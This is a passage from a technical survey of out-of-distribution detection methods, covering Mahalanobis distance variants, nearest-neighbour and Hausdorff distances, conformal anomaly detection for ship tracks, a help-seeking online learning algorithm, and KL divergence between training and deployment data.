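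The subtraction also cancels real novelty. If an input lies ten standard deviations from the mean in a direction that the classes share, it adds 100 to both distances and nothing to their difference. This is acceptable when the novel inputs are new classes that look much like the old ones, but it could hurt detection when the equipment or the kind of image is new. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, report an average AUROC of 0.629 for the relative distance on three medical imaging tasks, compared with 0.835 for the plain one. They did not test why, but cancelled novelty would produce this pattern.

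Li and colleagues also found that the relative distance helped ResNets detect ImageNet-OOD but had little effect on vision transformers or made them worse at it. This distance estimates the irrelevant directions from training data alone, but that data cannot show which directions will matter for a particular set of OOD images.

### Feature length and unequal classes

Sometimes the features contain the signal but do not form the clouds that the formula assumes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, started from a puzzling comparison between two image classifiers. SwinV2-B was the more accurate on ImageNet, at 87.1% against 84.5% for a vision transformer. Yet with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, its Mahalanobis detector also accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, an OOD collection from which the compilers had removed any familiar objects. The vision transformer's detector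 accepted 31.3%. (Müller and Hein call the share of OOD images accepted the false positive rate, the reverse of the convention used here.)

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, ‖Φ(*x*)‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. If the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B were Gaussian, the length would hardly vary within a class, but it varied widely both within and between classes. Classes with long feature vectors also tend to be more spread out, which is a problem for a detector that uses one covariance matrix for all classes.

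For example, suppose a single variable has a standard deviation of 1 in a tight class and 3 in a loose class of the same size. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. A novel input 4 away from the tight class's mean is very unusual for that class, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 4/2.24 = 1.8, below the 99% cutoff of 2.58. An ordinary member of the loose class, 6 away from that class's mean, has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.7 and triggers a false alarm.

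In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got low OOD scores whether or not they resembled the training data. This explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept a plain black square or a single block of colour, since such images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

The repair is to divide every feature vector by its length:

Φ̂(*x*) = Φ(*x*) / ‖Φ(*x*)‖

The engineer scales each training feature vector to unit length, which keeps only its direction, before estimating the means and covariance. Each new input's feature vector is scaled in the same way. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD collections, this reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as for the vision transformer. Müller and Hein also tested three networks on 17 kinds of very simple synthetic image,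 counting a failure whenever the detector accepted more than 10% of one kind. The plain distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds for the three networks, while the normalised distance failed on none.

A single network accounts for some of the average gain. On one ResNet-50 trained with an unusual method, the plain detector accepted 95.5% of OOD images and the normalised one accepted 44.5%. Without that network, the average improvement falls from 7.6 points to about 6.6, which is still large for a change that consists of one division.

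Normalisation failed to help only three of the 44 networks, and these exceptions support the diagnosis. Two were vision transformers trained with the same recipe as the one in the opening comparison, whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian would predict. For that transformer, normalisation slightly raised the average share of OOD images accepted, from 25.7% to 28.3%. Feature length can evidently carry some useful information when it is not distorting the covariance.

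Janiak and colleagues made the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing the features by ‖Φ(*x*)‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD collections, and for some it was negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They select β without OOD data, using two properties of the training features: the number of directions in which neighbouring features vary, and how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. On 12 vision transformers, the average share of OOD images accepted was 37.2% with the plain distance, 36.0% with Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% with the selected β. Full normalisation helped much less here than in Müller and Hein's test, so an engineer shouldn't expect a seven-point improvement on any given network.

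### Collapse onto the class directions

Training a classifier for a long time tends to produce neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. The means of *C* classes differ in at most *C* − 1 directions, so a fully collapsed network with ten classes uses nine directions, however many features it has. This is ideal for classification, but a novel input may differ from the training data in one of the other directions, to which the network now barely responds.

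Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that the problem is worst when all the training images look alike. In a set of microscope slides of colon tissue, for example, every image has the same general appearance. That appearance doesn't help distinguish the classes, so training doesn't encourage the network to preserve it. They trained networks on eight such datasets, and in six of them the features varied in about as many directions as there were classes. The colon network had six classes and 2,048 features, but these effectively varied in about five directions.

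Their main theorem concerns what they call variance-discriminability mismatch: the directions that separate OOD from in-distribution inputs are ones in which the training features hardly vary. It splits each feature vector into a part within the class directions and a part outside them. Suppose the outside part has an average squared length of at most τ² for both kinds of input, and the two kinds differ by at most ε within the class directions. Then the distributions of their OOD scores are at most ε + 4τ² apart, where the gap is the average amount by which the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. (The τ² term is right for squared distances. For plain distances, the first step of the proof gives a term of order τ, which also vanishes as τ shrinks.)

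A detector can still work when the gap between the groups' scores is small, because a threshold can separate the groups if the scores within each one vary even less than the gap. Yang and colleagues present the theorem as a way to tell when a detector may fail, and it is more convincing for that purpose than as a limit on performance.

Formally, the theorem covers only detectors that use straight-line distance to nearby training examples. Mahalanobis distance should avoid the problem because it magnifies small offsets in quiet directions, where the training data vary little, but shrinkage removes much of this advantage. Suppose the training variance in a quiet direction is 0.0001 and an OOD input is offset by 0.1, or ten standard deviations. Without shrinkage, this direction adds 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to the squared distance. If shrinkage adds a constant κ = 0.1 to every variance, the direction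 adds only 0.01/0.1001, or about 0.1. In general, the quiet directions together add at most on the order of τ²/κ.

Turning shrinkage off is risky because ordinary new inputs are less tightly clustered than the training examples, and they too can be many training standard deviations from the mean in a low-variance direction. Shrinkage also sometimes improves detection directly. When Li and colleagues moved the covariance of a ResNet-50's features towards the identity matrix in steps, the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose at every step, even though the Gaussians fit the ordinary images less and less well. The network's low-variance directions apparently contained more noise than signal.

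Because the scoring formula can't restore what training has suppressed, Yang and colleagues change the training. Their method uses a teacher, a frozen copy of DINOv2, which is an image model pretrained on varied pictures without labels. For each training image, they take the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the classes, leaving a vector *u*(*x*) that mostly describes general appearance. The classifier must then learn to predict *u*(*x*) as well as the class:

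loss = classification loss + *w* · (1 − cos(*h*(Φ(*x*)), *u*(*x*)))

where *h* is a small extra network, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and *w* sets the weight of the second task. After training, they discard *h* and the teacher, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

For a ResNet-50 with a Mahalanobis detector, this raised the AUROC, averaged over the eight datasets, from 0.912 to 0.956 on images from entirely different domains, such as a street sign among tissue slides. On new classes from the same domain, such as an unfamiliar type of tissue, it rose from 0.724 to 0.776. The teacher's DINOv2 features alone separated different domains almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996, but separated new classes poorly, with 0.623.

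### Using the distance to every class

The standard score keeps the distance to the nearest class mean and throws the others away. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that the rest contain information when a network has partly collapsed. An ordinary image is close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. An OOD image tends to be moderately far from every mean, so its distances vary less. They therefore subtract a multiple of the variance across classes:

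score(*x*) = min over *c* of D_c²(*x*) − α · Var_c(D_c²(*x*))

with features scaled to unit length, as in Mahalanobis++. Suppose there are ten classes. An ordinary image has a squared distance of 2 to its own class and 50 to each of the other nine, which gives a variance of 207. A novel image has a squared distance of 20 to the nearest class and 40 to the others, with a variance of 36. The standard scores are 2 and 20. With α = 0.05, they become about −8 and 18, so the gap grows from 18 to nearly 27.

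The measured gain is modest. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five OOD collections, the AUROC rose from 0.878 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.886, and the share of OOD images accepted fell from 47.4% to 44.7%. Normalising the features had already raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.878 in the same test. The variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599. Kim and Yoon also chose α using validation images from one of the five OOD collections, which gave the method a small advantage. However, a version with no α to tune did about as well on the only network they tested it on in their reported results.

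The gain was larger on networks with enough features for the class means to be equally far apart, which takes at least 999 features for a thousand classes. It was about 0.012 on the two networks with more features than classes and 0.003 on a vision transformer with only 768 features.

Kim and Yoon prove that the variance is higher for ordinary inputs than for an OOD input if the features are sufficiently collapsed and the OOD input's features point well away from every class mean. The dogs in the three-class experiment do not meet the second condition, because their features coincide with those of cats. Their distances to all three class means are therefore the same as a cat's, and so is the variance.

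### Combining layers

Every repair so far uses only the last layer of features, where a classifier has had the most opportunity to discard information that doesn't help it classify. Lee and colleagues' original detector also used earlier layers, combining them with weights learned from examples. Krumpl and colleagues found that these weights depend heavily on the OOD examples used to learn them. The largest weights went to early layers for tissue slides, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the weights also differed between two OOD collections. The weighted detector had an average AUROC of 0.984 on the medical tasks and 0.544 on ImageNet.

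Their alternative, PRISM, avoids the weights by joining the layers before measuring any distance. It averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the result to unit length so that no layer dominates, and puts the layers end to end in one long vector. Principal component analysis on the training data then finds the 512 directions with the most variance. The OOD score is a product:

score(*x*) = D²_main(*x*) · ‖*r*(*x*)‖²

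D²_main is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, measured within the 512 directions, and *r*(*x*) is the part of the feature vector outside them. The method needs no OOD examples, and Krumpl and colleagues used the same settings throughout. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Images | Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
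| Medical, three tasks | 0.835 | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.949 |
| Industrial inspection, four tasks | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.961 | 0.966 |

On ImageNet, neither normalisation nor extra layers made any practical difference. The network there was a ResNet-50, as was the third network that normalisation failed to help in Müller and Hein's test. The extra layers helped on the medical tasks, where ‖*r*(*x*)‖² alone reached 0.957, slightly better than the full product. Novel medical images therefore seem to differ mostly in directions where the training images barely vary, which may also be why the relative distance does so badly on them.

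### Why no repair wins everywhere

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared a wide range of detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using several training methods and four training sets. It ranked the detectors by how well their scores separated trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones, which is a broader task than spotting OOD inputs. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best for near OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less like the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector falls outside the main directions of the training data.

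Changing a model's training recipe is enough to change how detectors rank. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work by Krumpl and others, who tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, and found that no detector was best for all of them.

An engineer can partly predict these changes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier took eight measurements of how far a network had collapsed and trained a simple model to predict from them which detectors would be competitive. They fitted the model on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another, without any OOD data for the new networks. They then measured the performance gap between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best detector overall. This gap was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. The comparison somewhat overstates the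 shortlist's advantage, because it assumes that someone can pick the best detector on the list, which normally takes OOD examples.

### Do larger pretrained models solve the problem?

One objection to Li and colleagues is that a network trained on three classes is too simple to represent large pretrained models. These models are trained on far more data and have learned far more features, so they should confuse fewer novel inputs with familiar ones, and on many benchmarks they do. Müller and Hein tested several networks in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes and one pretrained first on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. With Mahalanobis++, pretraining reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 44.6% to 24.3% for ConvNeXt-B and from 36.2% to 18.8% for ConvNeXtV2-L. The best of the 44 networks, a large pretrained transformer, accepted 17.7%.

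Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps, but they object that the improvement is slow and incomplete on hard cases. They repeated the oracle test on 12 networks, up to ViT-G/14, a very large version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with ViT-G/14's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%. The best of six practical detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, and using OOD data to choose the right directions recovered much of the difference. So a larger model learns more of the distinguishing features, but the detector still has to select the right ones.

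Part of the benefit may also come from pretraining on the classes that the benchmark treats as novel, because ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in accuracy on the ordinary classes. They measured this with softmax confidence, but the same overlap could inflate the results of a distance detector. An engineer who expects novel inputs to be everyday objects can reasonably count on this benefit, since pretraining will have covered most of them. The benchmark results are much weaker evidence about inputs that are also new to the pretrained model.

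Adapting a pretrained model to a narrow task can also undo some of the gain. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on their single-domain datasets, its features varied in fewer directions as training went on, and detection errors tended to rise. Leaving the model frozen avoids this, but frozen DINOv2, the teacher model, scored 0.623 on new classes from a familiar domain.

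## Hausdorff distance and distance to the nearest training example

A Mahalanobis detector replaces the training data with a few means and a covariance matrix. An engineer can instead keep the training examples and measure how far a new input is from them, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Hausdorff distance, which Felix Hausdorff introduced in 1914, measures the distance between whole sets. Several current detectors build on its single-input form, the distance to the nearest training example.

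### Two directions, two answers

The directed Hausdorff distance from a set A to a set B takes each point of A, finds the distance to the nearest point of B, and keeps the largest of these distances:

h(A, B) = max over *a* in A of ( min over *b* in B of d(*a*, *b*) )

where d is any measure of distance between two points. The symmetric Hausdorff distance H(A, B) is the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A).

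Suppose the training set T is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a batch B contains 2.4, 5.1 and 5.2. The nearest training points are 2, 5 and 5, at distances of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so h(B, T) = 0.4. In the other direction, the training point farthest from the batch is 10, whose nearest batch point is 5.2, so h(T, B) = 4.8. The symmetric distance is the larger of the two, 4.8, even though every batch value is within 0.4 of a training value.

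The 4.8 arises because the batch has no values above 5.2. This sensitivity to what the batch lacks is useful for checking whether a test set covers the full range of the training data, but it is a nuisance in a novelty alarm, because almost any small batch leaves out most of the training data.

For a single input *x*, the symmetric distance is the distance to the farthest training point. If the training points are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the input 5 falls in the gap between the two groups, yet its symmetric distance is 5, the lowest possible for any input. An exact copy of the training point 0 has a symmetric distance of 10. The directed distance from the input to the training set is 3 for the input 5 and 0 for the copy, so a novelty detector needs the directed distance.

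For a batch, the directed distance is the largest of many distances, so it tends to rise with the size of the batch even when nothing is novel. If 1% of ordinary inputs exceed some threshold, a batch of 100 ordinary inputs will exceed it 63% of the time. The threshold for a batch therefore has to come from ordinary batches of the same size.

### What one stray example does

Suppose a corrupted value of 40 gets into the training set of 0 to 10. The symmetric distance to the batch jumps from 4.8 to 34.8, because 40 is now the training point farthest from the batch. The directed distance from the batch to the training set stays at 0.4, but the corrupted value makes anomalies near it look normal. A new value of 39 used to be 29 away from the nearest training point and is now only 1 away. This damage is local, whereas outliers in a Mahalanobis detector shift the mean and stretch the whole ellipse.

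Partial Hausdorff distance replaces the maximum with a quantile. In the example, each of the twelve training points has a distance to its nearest batch point, and leaving out the largest of these distances brings the result back to 4.8. However, the measure can miss a few truly novel points because it discards the largest distances. For example, using the 95th percentile on a batch of 100 camera frames ignores the five most distant ones.

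A single input has only one distance, so a quantile doesn't help. The detector can instead use the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example. With *k* = 2, the value 39 scores 29 again, because its second-nearest training point is 10. The detector now ignores any group of fewer than *k* training examples, whether they are errors or rare but legitimate cases. If a training set has 20 photographs of LaPerm cats and *k* is 50, at least 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours of a new LaPerm photograph must show something else.

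Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, average the distances to the 25 nearest neighbours to reduce sensitivity to outliers. If an input has 24 close neighbours and a distant 25th, the average rises by only a twenty-fifth of the extra distance, whereas the distance to the 25th neighbour rises by all of it. But if an input is near one stray example, the distance to the 25th neighbour is more robust, because the stray example still lowers the average slightly.

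They use the score to estimate how accurate a classifier is on new, unlabelled data. Any input whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of distances on held-out data counts as a probable mistake, however confident the classifier is. Across 13 image classification tasks, this reduced the error in the accuracy estimate by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method.

### Nearest neighbours in feature space

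Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turned the *k*-th-neighbour distance into a standard OOD detector. They pass every training image through a trained network, scale each feature vector to unit length and store it. They compute a new image's vector in the same way, and its OOD score is the straight-line distance to its *k*-th nearest stored vector. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

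They were motivated by the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis distance, which a normality test rejected for the features of every class they examined. They compared the two distances on the same networks. The table gives the average share of OOD images accepted. They call this the false positive rate, which reverses the convention used here. Contrastive training pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of other images apart.

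| Network and training data | Mahalanobis | *k*-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| The same, contrastive training | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 63.2% | 38.0% |

The neighbour distance has the better average in every row, but it isn't better on every collection. On the first network, Mahalanobis distance accepted fewer OOD images in three of the five collections. In SVHN, for example, it accepted 9.2% of the house-number photographs, against 28.0% for the neighbour distance. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two collections.

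Scaling the features to unit length matters at least as much as the choice of distance. When Sun and colleagues skipped this step on the contrastive ImageNet network, the neighbour detector accepted about 99% of OOD images. In-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two in-distribution vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart, while an OOD vector of length 5 at 70 degrees from one of them is only 9.5 away from it. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 and 1.15, so the OOD vector is correctly the farther one. Müller and Hein later found that the same scaling greatly improves Mahalanobis distance on most networks, so some of the advantage in the table may come from the scaling.

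The neighbour distance is also a rough estimate of density. If the *k*-th neighbour is at distance *r*, then *k* of the *n* training examples lie within a ball of radius *r* around the input, which gives

density ≈ *k* / (*n* × volume of the ball)

For the training points 0 to 10 and *k* = 2, the second-nearest neighbour of the input 5.2 is 0.8 away. The "ball" is an interval of length 1.6, and the density estimate is 2/(11 × 1.6) = 0.11. For the input 12, the second-nearest neighbour is 3 away and the estimate falls to 0.03. Flagging a large neighbour distance is therefore the same as flagging a low estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that this rule matches the best possible classifier built on the estimated density, if OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. New dog breeds violate this assumption because they cluster close to the old breeds, so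 the theorem gives little assurance on near OOD inputs.

Keeping the training data takes a lot of memory. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, which at 2,048 features each take up roughly ten gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the means and covariance of a Mahalanobis detector. *ReMaD* (2026) gives the computation needed to compare each input with stored samples as a reason to prefer Mahalanobis distance. Sun and colleagues mostly avoided these problems by using a random 1% of the training images and reducing *k* from 1,000 to 10. Their detector did just as well and added almost nothing to the time per image. But a random 1% of a category with 50 photographs will often contain none of them, so sampling this way makes the detector worse on rare cases.

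Recent comparisons treat neighbour distance as one strong option among several. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tests it against other methods, including a multi-scale version of Mahalanobis distance, which performed best. One successor, NNGuide, weights a score computed from the classifier's outputs by the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that, for convolutional networks, NNGuide was among the geometry-based scores that narrowed the gap with better-performing scores as the shift became more severe.

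Neighbour distance depends on the network's features as much as Mahalanobis distance does, and it has no covariance matrix to magnify small differences in directions where the training features vary little. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers to preserve information about general appearance, the share of images from other domains that were accepted fell by 12.9 percentage points with a neighbour detector and by 11.6 points with Mahalanobis distance.

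### The cost of covering the support

Thresholding the nearest-neighbour distance gives an estimate of the support of the training distribution. Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, studied the estimate formed by the union of balls of radius ε around the training points. An input outside every ball is abnormal, which is the same as saying that its directed Hausdorff distance to the training set exceeds ε. A Mahalanobis detector uses ellipsoids around the class means instead, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses boxes.

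The union of balls can follow a support of any shape, including one with holes or several separate pieces. If ε is too small, the balls leave gaps that contain ordinary inputs, and if it is too large, they extend beyond the support. ε can shrink as the training set grows, but it must shrink slowly enough that the number of training points within ε of any typical location keeps growing.

In many dimensions this takes an impossible amount of data. If a line of length 1 is divided into cells of width 0.1, ten examples can cover it with one per cell. A square needs 100, and a ten-dimensional cube needs 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Filling that cube with balls of radius 0.1 would still take about four billion, even if they fit together without gaps or overlaps.

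The same arithmetic affects the scores. With a million examples spread evenly through the ten-dimensional cube, a typical new input from the same distribution is roughly a fifth of the cube's width from its nearest neighbour. A thousand times more data only halves that distance. "Near the training data" therefore means very little, because even ordinary inputs aren't especially near it.

Neighbour detectors can work with 2,048 features because real features concentrate around a much smaller number of directions instead of spreading evenly through a cube. Coverage depends roughly on that smaller number, so ordinary inputs are easier to cover. This does not ensure that a detector will catch a novel input that the network places in the same narrow region.

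### Comparing a training set with a test set

*Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) applies the symmetric distance to whole datasets. A network takes two pictures of simple shapes and outputs which shape is larger, darker or further to the right. The training shapes come from the lower part of the range, for example the smaller sizes, and the test shapes from the upper part. The network reduces each picture to a short vector and compares the two by subtracting one vector from the other.

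When each vector was a single number, the network was right on 94% of size comparisons in the unseen range, compared with 80% for a conventional network. Accuracy was lower with vectors of more dimensions. To find a possible explanation, the study computed the Hausdorff distance between two sets, the vector differences for all training pairs and those for all test pairs, after rescaling both by the training mean and standard deviation. This distance grew with the number of dimensions, which fits the idea that extra dimensions give test pairs more room to differ from all the training pairs.

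The trend is suggestive, but distances between rescaled points grow with dimension even without a shift. Two independent draws from the same bell curve in *d* dimensions are about √(2*d*) apart, or 1.4 for one dimension and 4.5 for ten. Measuring the distance between the training pairs and fresh pairs from the training range would separate this effect from a real shift. The symmetric distance also depends on the most isolated pair in either set, so it can misrepresent the test set as a whole.

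### Ship tracks and the false-alarm guarantee

Hausdorff distance suits the tracks of ships and vehicles well because each track is a set of positions, and two tracks can have different numbers of points. According to *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, only a few human analysts monitor the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic Sea. In *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, Laxhammar and Falkman (2011) proposed a detector for this kind of surveillance. It scores a new track by summing its directed Hausdorff distances to the *k* nearest earlier tracks.

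The directed distance is useful here because an alarm should come while the ship is still under way. Suppose earlier ships sailed a straight route 10 kilometres long, and a new ship has covered the first 3 kilometres, a tenth of a kilometre to one side. The directed distance from the new track to an old one is 0.1 kilometres. The symmetric distance is about 7 kilometres, because it also counts the part of the old track that the new ship hasn't reached. The directed distance also never falls as the new track gets longer, so an alarm stays on once it has been raised. However, it ignores the order of the points. A ship sailing the wrong way down a lane covers the same positions as a ship sailing the right way, so its distance is zero unless the data include its heading.

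To turn scores into alarms, Laxhammar and Falkman use conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new score with earlier ones by rank. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, their 2012 paper, sets out the procedure. The detector computes a score for every track, old and new, relative to all the others. It then calculates

*p* = (number of higher scores + τ × number of equal scores) / *n*

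where *n* is the number of tracks including the new one, τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new track counts as equal to itself. The detector flags the track if *p* is below a chosen level ε.

With 199 earlier tracks and ε = 0.01, the detector flags a new track when its score is among the two highest of the 200. If all 200 tracks come independently from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely for the new one, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/200, or exactly 1%. This requires neither a Gaussian assumption nor a large sample. With only 49 earlier tracks, the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but even the most extreme track possible has *p* = τ/50, which is below 0.01 only half of the time, so the detector misses half of such tracks.

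The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a useless score. A detector that scored tracks at random would also have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 1% of smugglers. The rate is also an average over all traffic, so the false alarms may fall mostly on one unusual but legitimate ferry route. At 1%, some 3,500 ordinary tracks would still produce about 35 false alarms.

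The assumption that the tracks share one distribution is hard to meet in practice. A new port or a change of season alters ordinary traffic, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The detector also adds new tracks to its memory. Laxhammar and Falkman warn that adding every track corrupts the memory with anomalies, while adding only the unflagged tracks biases it. As a compromise, they propose having a person check the flagged tracks and leave out the confirmed anomalies. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, state the requirement slightly more generally as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information, and point to a growing literature on what to do when the examples are not exchangeable.

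Neighbour distances are unreliable when the training data is much denser in some regions than in others. Suppose ordinary tracks are 10 metres apart in a harbour and 1,000 metres apart at sea. A boat in the harbour that is 200 metres from any usual track is behaving oddly, but its neighbour distance is lower than that of every ordinary ship at sea. In the 2012 paper, Laxhammar and Falkman therefore switch to the local outlier factor, which divides the average density around an input's neighbours by the density around the input itself. The factor is about 1 for the ships at sea and about 20 for the boat. Laxhammar and Falkman also compute it separately for each stretch of a track, so that a long normal voyage doesn't hide a short detour.

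The features of a neural network can cluster more tightly for some classes than for others in the same way, so Roschewitz and Glocker give each class its own distance threshold. The local outlier factor is not a safe default for such features. In Sun and colleagues' test on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 40.1% of OOD images, while the plain neighbour distance accepted 11.1%.

### Asking for help when no similar case is close

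Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use distance to earlier cases to decide when an agent may act alone. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff μ of a step is the chance of avoiding irreparable harm in that step, so the chance of avoiding it over the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes a payoff, because one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

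For this to be possible, advice about one case has to be worth something in similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption local generalization. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then

| μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′)) | ≤ L · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

for some constant L. In words, using the mentor's action from a similar case *x*′ costs at most L times the distance between the cases. With L = 0.1 and cases 0.02 apart, the extra risk is at most 0.2 percentage points.

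The algorithm keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and draws a policy at random according to the weights. Before taking the action this policy proposes, it finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor chose the same action. If that case is too far away, it asks for help and stores the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

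Restricting the search to cases with the same action makes this algorithm safer than an ordinary novelty detector. Suppose a self-driving car proposes to drive on at a crossing. The nearest case in memory is almost identical, but the mentor braked there, and the nearest case in which the mentor drove on is far away. A plain nearest-neighbour score would treat the crossing as familiar, while this algorithm would ask the mentor what to do.

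Plaut and colleagues first prove that local generalization isn't enough by itself. They divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. An agent that asks in only a few of the sections has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries little risk, because the sections are short and the assumption limits how bad an action can be, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, about half a million guesses are wrong, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving them all is about four in a million, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

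If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under standard conditions, the agent's extra risk over the whole run and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. How fast they shrink depends on *n*, the number of input dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the share of steps falls as T^(−1/(4*n*+2)), where T is the number of steps. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes a million times as many steps with one dimension and 10⁴² times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need far less help. As with the ten billion cells, the number of steps grows with the number of dimensions because the agent needs a remembered case near every place it might go.

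The distance need not be in physical space, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that any OOD score could replace it. Their guarantee still requires a distance that satisfies local generalization. If two situations have identical features but require different actions, the inequality fails for every L, because its right-hand side is zero and copying the wrong action still carries risk.

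## Kullback-Leibler divergence between training and deployment data

KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, can measure how much the proportions of different kinds of input change between training and deployment. Only these proportions change when the pedestrian detector is used abroad, so distance to the nearest training example doesn't reveal the difference. For example, crowds might appear in one in ten training frames but in half the frames abroad.

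### Extra surprise

An outcome with probability *q* has a surprise of −ln *q*, measured in nats. A certain outcome has a surprise of zero, and a one-in-ten outcome has a surprise of 2.30. Let P be the deployment distribution and Q the training distribution. KL divergence is the extra surprise, on average, for someone who expects Q when the inputs really come from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln( P(*x*) / Q(*x*) )

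For continuous inputs, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

In the pedestrian example, Q is (0.9, 0.1) and P is (0.5, 0.5). Someone who expects the training proportions has a surprise of 0.11 at each ordinary frame and 2.30 at each crowd, for an average of 1.20. Someone who knows the new proportions has an average surprise of 0.69. The difference, 0.51 nats, is KL(P‖Q).

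Swapping the training and deployment distributions changes the divergence. A detector trained on (0.5, 0.5) and used on (0.9, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. The divergence is larger when a rare case becomes common in deployment than when a common case becomes rare. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, and a reported value is ambiguous unless the direction is given.

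### Which direction exposes missing coverage

The choice of direction matters most when one distribution contains something the other lacks. Suppose 1% of deployment frames show kangaroos, which never appear in training, and the other 99% are distributed as in training. The kangaroo term of KL(P‖Q) is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), which makes the divergence infinite. KL(Q‖P) averages over training frames, none of which shows a kangaroo, so it reflects only that ordinary frames are 1% rarer in deployment. It equals ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

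To check whether the training data covers deployment, an engineer should put the deployment distribution first in the divergence. With the order reversed, the divergence becomes infinite when the deployment data lacks something the training data includes, which is usually less of a concern.

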